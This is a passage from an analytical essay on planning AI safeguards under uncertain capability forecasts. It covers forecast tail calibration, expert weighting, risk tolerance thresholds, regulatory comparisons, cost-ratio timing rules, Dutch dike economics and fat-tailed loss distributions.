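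A trend-based forecast of how well models perform without first writing out their reasoning was also too slow. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that the time horizon under this condition could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks and put its 50% time horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end exceeds the median forecast for 2028. The researchers warn that the estimate is rough because Astra is near the limit of what the test can measure, and the comparison is again with a median forecast.

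Cotra's forecast comes closer to testing a tail because she published an 80th percentile. A month after making it, she guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours, two and a half times her 80th percentile, by the end of 2026 if anyone could measure it. But her revised guess is still only a forecast, and the accuracy of an 80th percentile is weak evidence about the accuracy of a 95th.

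Two existing forecasting questions will test stated tails directly. In the survey that covered LiveCodeBench Pro, the median forecaster in every group gave a 5% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' tail will have failed badly, while the outcome will fall within the experts' 10% tail but not their 5% tail.

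### When progress was slower than predicted

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes very rapid progress towards AI systems that automate AI research. The project later compared the scenario with events and found that actual progress had been slower than it described.

Some of the shortfall was visible within months. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the forum comment *tdko's Shortform* compared it with the scenario's figures. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, while one of the curves behind the scenario reached four hours by the end of 2025. The best SWE-bench score was about 75%, but the scenario required 85% by the end of that month. A forum comment is a weak source, but later measurements support its point about time horizons, since even METR's May 2026 result was under four hours.

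None of this shows that the upper tail was too wide. *AI 2027* describes one scenario without giving it a percentile, although Lifland and Jurkovic published forecasts alongside it that gave a substantial chance of superhuman coding by the end of 2027. If the scenario were at the 95th percentile, we would expect actual progress to be slower 19 times in 20. A planner who planned for it would have prepared early, as usually happens with upper-tail cases.

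Slower progress persuaded some forecasters to make their tails thinner. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the author cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and considered arrival within three years roughly half as likely as before. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo moved his expected date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. New results led him to shorten his forecasts again the following spring. The AI Futures Project's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier still.

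New evidence should change a forecast, so a revision isn't necessarily an error. But a well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to move her date earlier next year, she should move it now. Forecasts moved both earlier and later in 2025 and 2026, which fits this standard better than the longer record does. In the large survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. Repeated moves toward earlier dates suggest that the older forecasts were too late overall, though changes in who answers such surveys could account for some of the shift.

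### Correcting the tail

A planner who suspects that a tail is too thin can widen it by the size of past errors. For each earlier question, she calculates

r = (outcome − median) / (95th percentile − median)

An r above 1 means the outcome went beyond the stated tail. Suppose she has 19 such questions and the largest r is 1.8. If a new forecast has a median of 50 points and a 95th percentile of 70, she raises the upper limit to 50 + 1.8 × 20, or 86 points. The next r is equally likely to have any rank among all 20, so there is a one in 20 chance that it is the largest and the outcome exceeds the new limit.

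This calculation holds only if the new question resembles the old ones. A jump in the pace of progress breaks that assumption, and so does moving from next year's benchmark score to the arrival of a dangerous capability several years away. The method is also hard to apply to the published AI record, because calculating r requires a 95th percentile and most of the results above include only a median. If nearly all past errors are in the same direction, the planner should shift the whole forecast, not just extend its upper end.

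A planner who knows only how often outcomes exceeded earlier tails can still make a rough adjustment. Suppose that, in the running example, outcomes had exceeded four of the forecasters' 20 previous 5% tails, a rate of 20%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. If the planner gave the stated 5% as much weight as those 20 results, she would average the two rates and use 12.5%. She would then need to finish before December 2027 to keep her exceedance probability at 5%. She has to judge how much weight the stated figure deserves.

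Another correction is to combine different experts' forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If this split applies to the variance, and the combined distribution is roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation is √2 times that of a typical expert. A capability level that this expert gives a 5% chance of being exceeded then has a 12% chance in the combined forecast. A planner who relies on one typical expert's tail may therefore be accepting more than twice the risk she intends.

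A planner can combine models by taking a weighted average of their forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow model gives a 1% chance of arrival by a certain date and a fast model gives 30%. If the planner weights them 80% and 20%, the combined chance is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. The fast model contributes 6 of those 6.8 percentage points, so the tail depends mainly on the weight the planner gives that model. Combining models can't add a possibility that all of them leave out, and it adds little when they rely on the same data, as many AI forecasts do with METR's trend.

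A planner can also give more weight to experts who have earned it. Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, sets the weights by testing experts on questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The organiser compares these shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ, over N questions:

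D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the organiser reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Two invented experts with 20 test questions each show how severely it punishes a thin upper tail:

| Expert (invented) | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
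|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0.02 |

An expert could stay calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the organiser also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and the organiser can set it to zero if calibration falls below a chosen minimum. If X and Y are equally informative, X receives about 45 times the weight of Y. The organiser uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the real question.

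Suitable test questions about AI are hard to find. The chi-squared calculation assumes independent answers, but AI benchmarks tend to move together, so one surprising model could ruin the score of an otherwise reliable expert. Questions about the past are also a problem because an expert may already know or half-remember the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a version of this problem in studies that test language models on resolved questions, where information about the outcome can leak into the test.

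Accuracy on short-run questions may also be a poor guide to whom to trust on long-run ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Weighting forecasts by short-run accuracy would therefore have done little to settle the disagreement. Such weighting may still be useful, because the long-term questions have not resolved and the most accurate short-run forecasters may turn out to be right about them. The Institute plans to identify the panelists who did best on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and examine their views on other topics, which is a step towards weighting by performance.

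The choice of weights can affect the early tail more than any other part of the calculation. In the running example, weighting the five invented forecasters equally gives a 5% chance of arrival by December 2027. If forecaster A, who gave 15%, did well on the test questions and received 60% of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other four, the chance would rise to 10%.

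## Turning a stated risk tolerance into a chance of being caught unprepared

After correcting a forecast's tail as well as she can, a planner still needs to know whether a 5% or a 10% chance of being caught unprepared is too high. Few people have an opinion about that chance, so the limits they state are usually on harm. The planner then has to work out how late a safeguard can be before harm exceeds those limits.

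### How people state a tolerance

British nuclear regulation states its risk tolerance as the probability of a given harm over a given period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a member of the public's annual risk of death from a single plant is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. They call such a limit a risk threshold.

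Some limits concern an increase in risk instead. A regulator might rule that a new AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such limits suit dangers that exist without AI. The increase has to be in percentage points because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The harder problem is choosing the baseline, which could be the risk without any AI, the risk with today's systems, or the risk with the systems that competitors are about to release. Under the last baseline, every developer can call its own contribution small by assuming that its competitors will be reckless.

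A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability, marks the point at which a developer must add safeguards. A planner can use it to identify which capability to forecast, but not to determine how large a chance anyone would accept of that capability arriving before the safeguards are in place.

Other statements of risk tolerance are general phrases without a number. Many industries have to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and Google promised in 2018 to go ahead with risky AI applications only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Someone has to put a number on such a phrase before it can be used to set a completion date for safety measures.

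### From tolerated harm to a completion date

Let q be the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready, which is the exceedance probability. Let h₁ be the chance of the harm if that happens and h₀ the chance of the harm otherwise. The overall chance of harm is then

P(harm) = q × h₁ + (1 − q) × h₀

If the people affected will accept a chance of harm of at most t, and h₁ is larger than h₀, rearranging gives the largest acceptable q:

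q ≤ (t − h₀) / (h₁ − h₀)

The numerator is the tolerated risk that remains after subtracting the harm that could happen even with the safeguard in place. The denominator is the harm added if the safeguard is late. If the tolerance is stated as an allowed increase in risk above h₀, it is already the numerator.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the people affected will accept a 0.2% chance of a particular catastrophe over the ten years to December 2036. The chance is 0.1% if the safeguard is ready in time and 2.1% if it isn't. Then q, the chance of being caught unprepared, can be at most 0.1 / 2.0, or 5%. The forecast reaches 5% in December 2027, so the safeguard must work by then. If h₁, the chance of catastrophe when the safeguard isn't ready, were 10.1% instead, q could be at most 0.1 / 10, or 1%. The forecast has no date for 1%, but if the probability rises evenly during 2027, it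 reaches 1% around March.

| Safeguard ready by (invented) | q | Chance of harm if h₁ = 2.1% | Chance of harm if h₁ = 10.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| June 2028 | 10% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| December 2029 | 25% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| December 2032 | 50% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Regulators in other fields already break risks down like this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration judges medical devices in trials by the likelihood that a device malfunctions, the likelihood that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. Splitting the risk this way lets AI forecasters estimate q while specialists in biological or computer security estimate h₀ and h₁.

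If t is below h₀, the risk is too high even with the safeguard ready, so no completion date is early enough and the planner needs a better safeguard. When t is only slightly above h₀, a small error in either can change the acceptable q by a large proportion. In the example, raising h₀ from 0.1% to 0.15% cuts the acceptable q from 5% to about 2.6%.

A planner who can't finish by December 2027 may still be able to reduce h₁. If the safeguard won't be ready until June 2028, when q is 10%, the risk stays within the tolerance as long as h₁ is no more than 1.1%. In this example, a temporary measure that roughly halves the harm from an early arrival therefore makes up for a six-month delay.

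All three risks must cover the same period. A tolerance of 0.02% per year comes to about 0.2% over ten years, and comparing the annual figure with a ten-year h₁ would make the limit ten times too strict. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle. But they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the resulting harm could fall outside an annual limit.

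The tolerance must also cover the same dangers as the forecast. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry then moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI planner with one overall tolerance and several dangerous capabilities must divide it among them. If a second capability arriving unguarded would add as much harm as the first, and h₀ already covers both, the two values of q can total at most 5%. An equal split gives each safeguard 2.5% and an earlier deadline.

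Treating h₁ as fixed makes late plans look safer than they are, because the danger probably grows the longer a capability is available without a safeguard. Suppose the invented forecast starts at zero in December 2026 and rises in straight lines between the dates in the table. When the capability comes first, the average gap is six months for a safeguard ready in December 2027 and almost three years for one ready in December 2032. If 2.1% is right for the six-month gap and the added chance of harm grows in proportion to the gap, planning for the median leaves a 5.9% chance of harm rather than the 1.1% in the table.

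### Working back from harm to capability

Koessler and colleagues want developers to do a similar calculation when they set capability thresholds. They object that developers now mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and pay little attention to how likely that is. A threshold chosen this way can be too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Thresholds for different dangers can also carry very different levels of risk, so that a developer spends heavily on one danger and too little on another.

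In their proposal, a company or regulator starts by setting a risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to the harm. For a biological attack, these might run from a terrorist group having the idea, through developing the weapon, to using it. The analysts use the risk model to estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold without further safeguards, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold against which the developer tests its models. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether plants need new generic requirements.

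The main advantage of stating a risk tolerance is that someone decides how much risk is acceptable before seeing the results. A company that has already built a profitable model has a strong incentive to judge the model's risk acceptable. A shared unit of harm also lets a planner compare cyberattacks with biological weapons, which is impossible when each is measured only on its own capability scale.

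Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risks well enough to follow risk thresholds mechanically. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts rely on models and expert judgement. Companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, but governments hold the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. Risk thresholds also give a company a reason to produce low estimates. Asking different assessors about different steps of an attack would prevent any one of them from controlling the final figure, and regulators could check the estimates. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, and use risk thresholds to help set them.

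The same doubts apply to h₀ and h₁, and a q of 5% is no more reliable than those estimates. Where experts disagree, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests using subjective probabilities to represent the uncertainty. If a planner considers 2.1% and 10.1% equally likely values of h₁, she should average them before using the formula. The average is 6.1%, which gives a largest acceptable q of about 1.7%. If she instead calculated a limit on q for each value and averaged the two limits, 5% and 1%, she would allow a q of 3%. The chance of harm would then be 0.28%, well over the tolerance.

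An error in the forecast has the same kind of effect. AI forecasters may put too little probability in the tails. If the true chance of arrival by December 2027 is 20% rather than 5%, the chance of harm is 0.2 × 2.1% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 0.5%. The people affected would then face two and a half times the risk they agreed to, even though the planner had met her deadline.

### Numerical limits outside AI

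Established industries have much lower limits than the invented 0.2%. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

A planner worried about catastrophes needs a limit on societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes this risk, the probability of an event with many deaths, from individual risk, the annual probability that one person dies. An event that kills 1,000 people in a country of 60 million adds very little to any one person's risk, but a government would rightly treat it as a disaster.

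Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of societal limits on risk, in which the acceptable annual probability of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The looser limit comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, which treat one in 10,000 as unacceptable. The stricter one comes from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, which treat even one in a billion as unacceptable. If the catastrophe in the running example killed 1,000 people, a 0.2% chance over ten years would be about two in 10,000 per year, twice the level the British rules treat as unacceptable. Adopting the British "acceptable" level would give t = 0.001% over ten years, which is a hundredth of h₀, so no completion date would satisfy it.

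This doesn't make the industrial figures right for AI. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits. The maritime industry did, by taking a ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applying it to shipping. This method would work badly for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific advances.

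Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also uses a numerical threshold, but to select which risks the government examines, not to set how much risk it tolerates. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below one in 100,000 per year, as well as those beyond its two-year horizon. They add that some forecasts put the risks from advanced AI well above this threshold. As a rough check, a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 27 in 100,000 per year. The threshold is therefore unlikely to exclude AI, but the horizon could, since most of the danger may lie beyond it.

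### What AI developers have to state

AI developers still mostly set their limits as capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where limits typically rest on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable. Mengesha and colleagues add that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

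The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires more, but a signatory can satisfy it without stating a value for t. The signatory's risk tiers must be measurable, refer to capabilities, and include at least one tier above what the model has reached. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. The signatory must separately estimate the probability and severity of each harm, though a label such as "moderate" is acceptable. It must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. A number would be most useful here, because it is hard to show that a capability threshold keeps risk below an unstated limit.

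Under the Code, a signatory must act before proceeding if the risk is already unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become so. Estimates of when its models will reach the next tier help it judge the second case, and it may use surveys and joint forecasts with other developers to make them. A template framework by METR (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, accordingly has a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

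The other provision requires a safety margin. When a signatory judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for later improvements in capability, tests that missed some of what a model could do, safeguards that people might get around, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The Code does not set the size of the margin. In the running example, a planner could aim for a 0.15% chance of harm instead of the permitted 0.2%. This halves the numerator, so the largest acceptable q falls from 5% to 2.5%. She could also raise her estimate of q to match the forecasters' past record, but if she does both, she should check that she isn't allowing for the same error twice.

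### Whose tolerance counts

A developer's risk limit may differ greatly from the one the public would choose. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By contrast, one respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online forum poll, answered 80% when asked for the lowest probability of doom that would make developing AGI unacceptable, though this is a single answer from a self-selected group.

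The aviation answer is hard to use in the formula. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per commercial flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. His figure of 4,000 implies about 600,000 deaths a year, compared with roughly 150 in aviation. An annual average like this does not distinguish steady losses from one enormous disaster, which regulators usually treat separately.

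The question about a 1% risk is easier to use, since it at least shows that half the respondents have a tolerance below 1%. But even for a tolerance of exactly 1%, the deadline depends heavily on h₁. With the invented figures, an h₁ of 2.1% allows a q of 45%, and the safeguard could wait until about spring 2032. An h₁ of 10.1% allows a q of only 9%, which moves the deadline to spring 2028. A survey of tolerance therefore isn't enough to set a completion date without an estimate of how dangerous a late safeguard would be.

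In the same survey, 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. The exact percentages call for some caution, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a delay in a survey and Noetel uses the results to argue for stricter regulation. The answers still suggest that many people would not accept the usual starting assumption of a safety plan, that planners can choose when the safeguard is ready but not when the capability arrives.

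The choice of stakeholder can change the deadline more than any refinement of the forecast. If the developer in the running example accepts a 1% chance of harm and the public accepts 0.2%, the same forecast with h₁ at 2.1% gives a deadline of spring 2032 for the developer and December 2027 for the public. Averaging the two tolerances would let people who profit from the technology offset the objections of people who only bear its risks. Giving everyone a veto would also fail, because one person whose tolerance is below h₀ could block every plan.

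The limits also have to apply to all developers together. If five companies are each allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, they can raise the public's risk by up to 0.5 points without any company breaking its own limit.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the thresholds. Regulators can consult the public, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, and protect vulnerable groups. For example, oil and gas facilities in the United States face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* traces the idea that acceptable risk depends on public values to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, and contrasts his approach with the arms-race reasoning of some AI developers.

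A regulator can set two limits, as many industries do, instead of reducing everyone's views to one figure. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a regulator set the limits at 0.3% and 0.2% in the running example, with h₁ at 2.1%. The safeguard would have to work by June 2028 at the latest, and the planner would have to aim for December 2027 unless the cost of finishing six months earlier were grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Two limits let the regulator consider cost without letting the developer decide how much danger other people should accept.

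### How firm a stated limit is

A company can change a limit it has set for itself. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The limit now depends partly on how close Anthropic's rivals are, which is unrelated to how much harm the public will tolerate.

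Such an exception is reasonable to argue for, because if a rival is about to develop the same capability, one company's pause may hardly change when the public has to face it. But people most need a limit to hold when companies are competing. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to override voluntary restraint, and Anthropic's change fits that pattern. Setting a threshold in advance can't prevent convenient reasoning later if the company is free to rewrite it.

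A company can also slow down without having promised to pause, as OpenAI did with Astra. A company that drops its pledge may therefore still pause, but outsiders have less reason to count on it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers some protection, because a signatory may proceed only if it has judged the risk acceptable. The signatory writes the criteria and may revise them, but it must record how and why it changed them and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

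A government that relies on a developer's pause should account for the chance that the pause won't happen. Suppose the government's own safeguard in the running example will be ready in June 2028, when q is 10%, and h₁ is 2.1%. If the developer were certain to hold the capability back until then, q would fall to zero. If the developer will do so only when it has a clear lead, and the chance of that is one in five, q is 8%. The chance of harm is then 0.26%, still above the tolerance of 0.2%.

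## Choosing a percentile from the costs of preparing too early or too late

Often nobody has stated a tolerance for the chance of being caught unprepared, and even when someone has, finishing earlier than it requires may be worth the money. In either case, a planner can compare the cost of having a safeguard too early with the cost of having it too late.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let E be the cost of each month that the safeguard is ready before the capability arrives. E includes staff, computing and any releases the developer holds back. Let L be the cost of each month that the capability is available without the safeguard, which is mostly the expected harm. As before, q is the chance that the capability arrives first.

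Suppose the planner considers finishing a month later. There is a chance of roughly 1 − q that the capability still won't have arrived, in which case she saves E. There is a chance of q that it will have arrived, in which case she loses L. Waiting is worthwhile as long as (1 − q) × E is larger than q × L. Since q rises the longer she waits, expected cost is lowest when the two are equal:

q × L = (1 − q) × E, so q = E / (E + L)

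If L equals E, q is 50% and the planner should plan for the median date. In the running example, if L is nine times E, q is 10% and the date is June 2028. If L is 19 times E, q is 5% and the date is December 2027. A shopkeeper deciding how many newspapers to order can weigh unsold copies against missed sales in the same way.

The next table shows how much each date's expected cost exceeds the best date's, in multiples of E. The calculation assumes that the probability of arrival rises evenly between the dates in the invented forecast.

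| Safeguard ready by (invented) | L = E | L = 9E | L = 19E |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 25.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| June 2028 | 20.7 | 0 | 3 |
| December 2029 | 9 | 13.5 | 48 |
| December 2032 | 0 | 112.5 | 282 |

A planner who is unsure whether L is nine or 19 times E loses at most three months' worth of E by choosing wrongly between the two. She loses far more if she plans for the median forecast when preparing too late is the worse mistake.

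If the safeguard costs a fixed amount in upkeep every month once it is ready, even after the capability has arrived, then each month of delay saves one month's upkeep. L is therefore the monthly harm minus the monthly upkeep. If the harm is ten times the upkeep, L is nine times E and q is 10%.

Any choice of q implies that L is (1 − q)/q times E, so a planner who prepares for the 1% date is assuming that being a month late is 99 times as bad as being a month early.

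The best date to finish depends on whose costs the planner counts. A developer bears most of E, while the public bears most of L. If L is nine times E but the developer bears only a ninth of L, its own two costs are equal and it would do best to finish in December 2032. Counting everyone's costs gives June 2028, four and a half years earlier. A stated tolerance limits this choice. In the running example, the planner has to finish by December 2027 even if the costs alone would justify June 2028.

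### The height of Dutch dikes

The classic analysis of this kind followed the North Sea flood of 1 February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands and caused 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. The Dutch government appointed a commission to prevent another such flood, and the commission asked mathematicians to help decide how high the dikes should be. Van Dantzig (1956) described their method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

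Dutch engineers once built each dike to withstand the highest flood recorded there. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder showed that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given height fell exponentially as the height increased, with no sign of an upper limit. Every dike therefore had some chance of the sea rising above it, and engineers had to choose how small to make that chance.

Suppose that raising the dikes costs k guilders per metre, on top of a fixed starting cost, and that a flood destroys everything behind them, worth V. The yearly chance of a flood is p, and it falls by a factor of e^(−a) for each metre added. At an interest rate r, all future flood losses have a present value of pV/r. A little extra height costs k per metre and reduces those losses by apV/r per metre. The total is lowest when these are equal:

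p = rk / (aV)

Cheaper building or more valuable land makes the best p smaller, just as a smaller E or a larger L makes the best q smaller. Van Dantzig's cautious estimates were 42 million guilders for k, 10 billion guilders for V, 2.6 for a, and 2% for r after allowing for economic growth. These estimates give a yearly flood chance of about three in 100,000 and a dike a little over six metres high. The existing dike was 4.25 metres high.

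Van Dantzig's full calculation also allowed for the land slowly sinking. When he gave every constant its least favourable plausible value and doubled V to cover lives and other losses without a market price, the result was 6.73 metres. He considered that combination rather pessimistic and settled on roughly six metres.

Large errors in V barely change this result, because the flood probability falls quickly as the dike gets higher. Doubling V adds only 27 centimetres to the dike. In the running example, doubling L from 9E to 18E brings the deadline forward by nearly six months. Meeting that earlier deadline may be much harder than building a slightly higher dike, since a planner who started late can't recover the lost time.

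Dutch cost-benefit analyses still used van Dantzig's formula when Eijgenraam's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* called his solution "both incomplete and wrong". Under the formula, each investment returns the dikes to the same flood probability. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) argues that in a growing economy the expected yearly loss matters instead of the flood probability, and that under some conditions this loss should stay within a constant range. If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the acceptable chance of a flood then roughly halves. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* improves the model and finds that the best policy is to raise the dikes periodically. An AI planner should likewise recalculate L from time to time. If hospitals and banks come to depend more heavily on software that a dangerous model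 could attack, a percentile that was strict enough in 2026 may be too lax two years later.

### Testing the assumptions

The cost-ratio rule assumes that losses grow in proportion to the delay. Losses from model theft don't, because a thief needs to copy the model only once. If protection arrives late, the developer may suffer nearly all of the loss in the first week of the delay.

Suppose finishing late causes a fixed loss K, however long the delay. Finishing in December 2027 instead of June 2028 lowers the chance of that loss by five percentage points, but adds about five and a half months of earliness on average. The earlier date is better only if K is more than about 111 times E, the loss from each month of earliness. If losses from lateness instead grow more than proportionally with the delay, for example because attackers share what they learn, the planner should finish earlier than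 the cost-ratio rule suggests.

The rule also needs a probability distribution that the planner trusts. Without one, she can ask how likely early arrival would have to be to justify the expense. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, did this for the Port of Los Angeles, which was considering whether to strengthen its terminals against extreme floods. They identified the conditions under which the investment would pay for itself, then asked whether those conditions were likely enough given the science.

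In the running example, suppose that finishing in December 2027 instead of June 2028 costs an extra $40 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the capability arrived between those dates. Finishing early is worth the money if the chance of arrival in that period is above 4%. The five invented forecasters from earlier put it at 13%, 7%, 3%, 1% and 1%. Finishing early is therefore worthwhile at their average of 5%, but not at their median of 3% or at three of the five individual forecasts. The planner's decision depends on whether A and B have good reasons for their high estimates, which is easier to investigate than the whole distribution.

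Sriver and colleagues also note that treating a well-understood quantity as deeply uncertain requires extra computing and analysis, while the opposite mistake can produce a plan that fails under conditions nobody examined. This is a reason to check a percentile against the break-even probability even when the forecast looks reliable.

Putting a price on the loss can be harder than estimating its probability. Van Dantzig considered valuing a life by what the state already spent to prevent deaths, for example at railway crossings and in factories, but the amounts varied enormously. Any sum per life that seemed acceptable as a general norm would have raised the dikes by barely a centimetre. He also thought a country should pay more to prevent a flood than the flood would cost, because a disaster brings disorder and shock that nobody can measure.

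Van Dantzig concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, had to choose the multiplier for these losses. The same applies to L. An analyst can estimate the damage from a cyberattack, but how much weight to give a thousand deaths is a political choice. It shouldn't be hidden inside a technical estimate, though van Dantzig admitted that some of it was hidden in his own, because his "best" values for the uncertain constants were rather arbitrary.

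### Losses beyond the percentile

A percentile gives the chance of being caught unprepared but not how bad the result would be. Financial risk managers face the same problem with value at risk, which is a percentile of losses. At the 95% level, it is the loss that a plan has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Two hypothetical plans, A and B, would each have a safeguard ready by December 2027. Only Plan A would also give a government agency the power and staff to shut down a dangerous model if the capability arrives early.

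| Chance (invented) | Loss under plan A | Loss under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | None |
| 5% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 4% | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $7 billion | $80 billion |

The value at risk is $1 billion for both plans. The conditional value at risk is (4 × 2 + 1 × 7) / 5, or $3 billion, for plan A, and (4 × 5 + 1 × 80) / 5, or $20 billion, for plan B. A planner who looked only at the 95th percentile would consider the plans equally safe and might drop the fallback to save money. The fallback prevents an average of $850 million in losses, so it would be worth buying at any price below that.

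Conditional value at risk is harder to estimate than value at risk because it depends on the rarest outcomes. If the $80 billion loss were really $160 billion, plan B's conditional value at risk would rise from $20 billion to $36 billion, while its value at risk would stay the same. Nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to tell whether the loss would be $80 billion or $160 billion. Still, a rough estimate of the worst cases is better than leaving them out, especially when deciding whether to have a fallback.

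### When the average has no limit

An average over the worst cases is useful only if it is finite. Suppose there is a 4% chance of losing $1 billion, a 2% chance of losing $2 billion, a 1% chance of losing $4 billion, and so on, with the probability halving each time the loss doubles. Each step adds $40 million to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the probability instead fell to a third each time the loss doubled, the total would be $120 million.

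Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that some real dangers resemble the first case. He showed that a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially, can arise simply because people don't know how widely outcomes vary.

Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve with an unknown spread. Economists can estimate the spread from past observations, but they can't rule out that it is much larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost like the bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but they remain fatter than the bell curve's with any finite amount of data.

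Weitzman combined this tail with the usual assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In his model, this value rises exponentially as growth gets worse, while the probability of very bad growth falls only as a power law. The rising value eventually outweighs the falling probability, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. The amount that society should give up today to secure it is apparently infinite too. He called this the dismal theorem.

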